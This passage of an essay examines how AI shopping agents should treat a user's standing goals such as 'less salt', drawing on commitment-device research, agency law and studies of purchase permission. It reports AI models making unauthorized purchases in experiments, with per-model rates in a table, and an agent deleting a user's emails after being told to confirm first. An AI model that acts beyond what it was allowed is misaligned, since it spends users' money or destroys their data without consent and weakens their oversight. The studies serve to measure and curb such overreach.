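A shopping agent could make this easy. The June shopper could tell it to list crisps last, show the salt in each basket or hide snacks after 9pm. But the company would still choose which settings to offer and which to turn on by default. If it offered five settings for eating less salt and none for spending less money, it would be steering her before she chose anything.

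*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users choose the AI's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks it through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the AI disagrees, it should briefly explain why, using the user's goals or relevant evidence, and the user can overrule it or change its role.

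For the June order, a concierge would buy the crisps, and a collaborator would ask whether "less salt" applied to them. A coach might point out that the basket has more salt than last week's, remind her of what she said in January, then buy the crisps if she still wanted them. She might want a coach for snacks and a concierge for everything else.

Anderson and colleagues write about relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, not shopping, and they haven't tested whether people do better with a role they chose. They acknowledge that letting users opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels can still influence which role people pick. For example, "coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge".

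All three roles let the user have the last word. A commitment device goes further by penalizing the user for giving in later, or by making it impossible. In *Healthier by Precommitment* (2014), Janet Schwartz and colleagues tested one on South African households that already received a 25 per cent discount on healthy groceries. Households could pledge to raise the healthy share of their purchases by 5 percentage points, on the condition that they would lose the discount in any month when they fell short. Thirty-six per cent agreed, although they could only lose money by it. Their healthy share rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points over the six months. Neither the households that declined nor a control group improved.

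Fewer people accept harsher terms. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes an offer to smokers in the Philippines, who could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven per cent signed up. People who sign up may also choose badly. *When Commitment Fails* (2020), by Anett John, reports another Philippine experiment, in which people could take a savings contract and choose their own penalty for breaking it. Of those who took the contract, 55 per cent broke it and paid the penalty.

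A sizeable minority want to restrict their future choices, but most people who received these offers turned them down. So an agent shouldn't treat a casual request for "less salt" as a request to be stopped from buying crisps.

### Whether January's self can bind June's

The classic example of a commitment device comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster treated this kind of self-binding as a sensible strategy for people who know they will not always be rational.

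The crew had an easy decision, because untying Ulysses would have killed him. The economist Thomas Schelling considered harder cases in his essays on self-command from the early 1980s. In one, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she demands it, and she later does. Schelling doubted that outsiders could always tell which request expressed what she really wanted. He also noted that the law doesn't normally enforce promises people make to themselves, since the person owed the promise can always cancel it.

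There is a case for following the instruction the shopper gave in January. She was planning for the whole year and had no snack in front of her, so present bias had less influence on her. If a craving can cancel the instruction, it will fail exactly when she needs it.

But in June she knows things she didn't know in January. She may have tried the reduced-salt crisps and disliked them, or learned that her blood pressure is normal. Her judgment could have been distorted in January instead, if she was feeling guilty after Christmas. Making the rule also required no sacrifice then, because she doesn't have to go without her crisps until June.

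Even defenders of binding instructions usually limit them to people who can no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow wishes a person expressed before developing dementia, even if she later seems to want something else. But if she is still competent and changes her mind, her new decision replaces the old one. A craving for crisps doesn't make the June shopper incompetent. The Restatement also supports following the June request, because a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, "notwithstanding any agreement" to the contrary, apart from special cases such as a power given as security.

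The shopper's January instruction has a stronger claim over her later orders if she planned for the conflict. Ulysses told his crew exactly what to do when he contradicted himself, and they only had to hold out until the ship had passed the danger. A shopper who says "Help me eat less salt" hasn't told the agent what to do if she changes her mind, or when the instruction ends. An agent might reasonably resist a later order if she had said, "Until Easter, if I ask for crisps after nine at night, make me wait until morning". The wait gives the craving time to pass without forbidding the crisps. Even then, agency law wouldn't let a human agent make her wait if she insisted on having them at once.

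Elster later became more cautious, concluding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many supposed cases of self-binding, including constitutions, are really cases of some people binding others. The same problem arises on a small scale in a household's grocery account: if the crisps are for the shopper's son, she is restricting him with a rule he didn't make.

### Permission to buy without asking

Knowing what a user likes doesn't tell an agent whether it may buy without checking first. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested this distinction for clothing and hotels. They started with real reviews in which people repeatedly raised one concern, such as shoes that were too narrow. From these they built scenarios in which everything favoured a purchase. The product suited the shopper's taste, its description answered her concern, the price was normal, she could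 return it and there was no rush. They then worsened one or two of these conditions at a time, for 270 cases in total.

Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Even in the favourable cases, they withheld permission for automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they wanted the agent to confirm first.

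When a product was described as a poor match for the user's taste, sixteen AI models went ahead with the purchase 89 per cent of the time, whereas only 29 per cent of the human answers would have allowed it. The researchers had pushed the models toward buying by telling them that the user had delegated the purchase, didn't want interruptions and would consider the task unfinished without a purchase. When the researchers instead told the models to buy only if certain and otherwise to ask, the models overstepped much less.

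The models did follow clear numerical limits. They almost never bought a product that cost 20 per cent more than the user's stated maximum (0.4 per cent of the time), although at the more permissive settings, price differences below that maximum had little effect on their choices. An agent might therefore follow "no more than 1.5 grams of salt in a ready meal" more reliably than "less salt", though nobody has tested this with food.

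Shimizu and colleagues then gave each model a short policy card for each person, with rules such as "confirm first when non-returnable". They used a simple statistical method to derive each card from that person's own answers. The table shows how often four of the 16 models bought something automatically when the person had not authorized it.

| Model | Without a card | With a card |
|---|---|---|
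| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The cards reduced unauthorized purchases in all 16 models but didn't eliminate them in any. With the cards, the models also missed 36 per cent of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15 per cent. The researchers derived the cards from the same cases used in the test, so the results show whether a model follows a card, not whether the card would suit new situations.

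The 15 people often disagreed with one another, so a single rule would have served many of them badly. After seeing 30 to 40 of a person's answers, the statistical method correctly predicted whether they would allow automatic purchase in about 79 per cent of other cases. It did no better than chance when it learned from answers about clothes and predicted answers about hotels, or the reverse, though this was tested only on the one person who judged all 270 cases. A grocery agent would have to learn from decisions about groceries, which a weekly basket of 40 items would supply quickly. The panel was also small, came from the researchers' own network and included two of the researchers.

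People could instead write the rules themselves, but a second experiment suggests that they tend to put off the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model reviewed the actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

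The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked, these people approved two thirds of the actions they hadn't requested, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. Overall, they blocked 40 per cent of unrequested actions, while the group that reviewed everything blocked 60 per cent. The third group may have been less suspicious because they thought their rules were protecting them. Part of the gap could also come from how Yan recruited, since everyone who joined the study late went into the third group.

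"Ask me before you swap anything" would have the same weakness for the January shopper, because she would have to decide on every swap while trying to finish the shopping. A rule that settles some cases in advance, such as "replace my ready meals but leave my crisps alone", would save her more effort.

A rule also has to be enforced. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to let another model review actions, with little explanation. They did let users change their permissions later, which most of the proposed systems did not address. A grocer could enforce a salt limit without relying on a language model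 to obey it, since the amount is printed on the packet and an ordinary program can check it before payment.

### A set of rules for "less salt"

The agent could have prevented most of the trouble in January by asking four questions. Does "less salt" apply to the shopper's usual products or only to new ones? May the agent replace products, or only suggest alternatives? How much extra may a replacement cost? When should the agent check whether she still wants less salt?

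Suppose it asked none of them. The table shows what it might then do with different orders, and how a clearer instruction would change that.

| What she orders | What she said earlier | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Her brand of crisps, by name | "Less salt" | Buys them, and suggests a lower-salt packet only if it has never done so before |
| "The usual" | "Less salt" | Asks once whether that covers the usual, and buys her usual products if she doesn't answer |
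| "The usual" | "Replace my ready meals if it costs no more than 20p extra" | Replaces the cottage pie, marks the change and buys her crisps |
| "Soup for dinner" | "Less salt" | Buys a lower-salt soup of an ordinary kind and price |
| "The usual" | Nothing about health | Buys it and stays silent about salt |
| A basket containing peanut butter | "I'm allergic to nuts" | Leaves out the peanut butter and asks |

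The second row is the most debatable. If the shopper never answers questions, her order will follow her habits instead of her goal every week. But she can answer the following week, and another week of crisps does little harm. The last row reverses the default because an allergic reaction could kill her.

Whether to ask depends on how many purchases the answer will settle. Suppose the agent has a 40 per cent chance of guessing wrong, a wrong packet costs the shopper 30p in lost enjoyment or health, and a question takes 25p worth of her attention. For a single packet, the expected loss from guessing is

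0.4 × 30p = 12p

so the agent should guess. If the answer would also govern the next 26 weekly orders, guessing wrong throughout would cost an expected £3.12, and the question is well worth asking.

If the shopper refuses the same swap twice, the agent should stop offering it until the next review. Buying salted crisps for a party is an exception and doesn't change her instruction. But if she reverses the same swap three times, the agent should ask whether to drop that part of the instruction. If she ignores a review, the agent could go back to suggesting swaps instead of making them, since she gave permission some time ago.

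Revoking the instruction should take one sentence or one tap, and no reason. The change should apply immediately to every order that hasn't shipped, unless she has set up a waiting period herself. Consumer Reports' standard for AI financial products similarly requires that people be able to override what the system does for them on its own. The agent should also undo the rule's effects on its records. If it has been sending her reduced-salt pies since January, "the usual" should go back to meaning the pie she chose herself.
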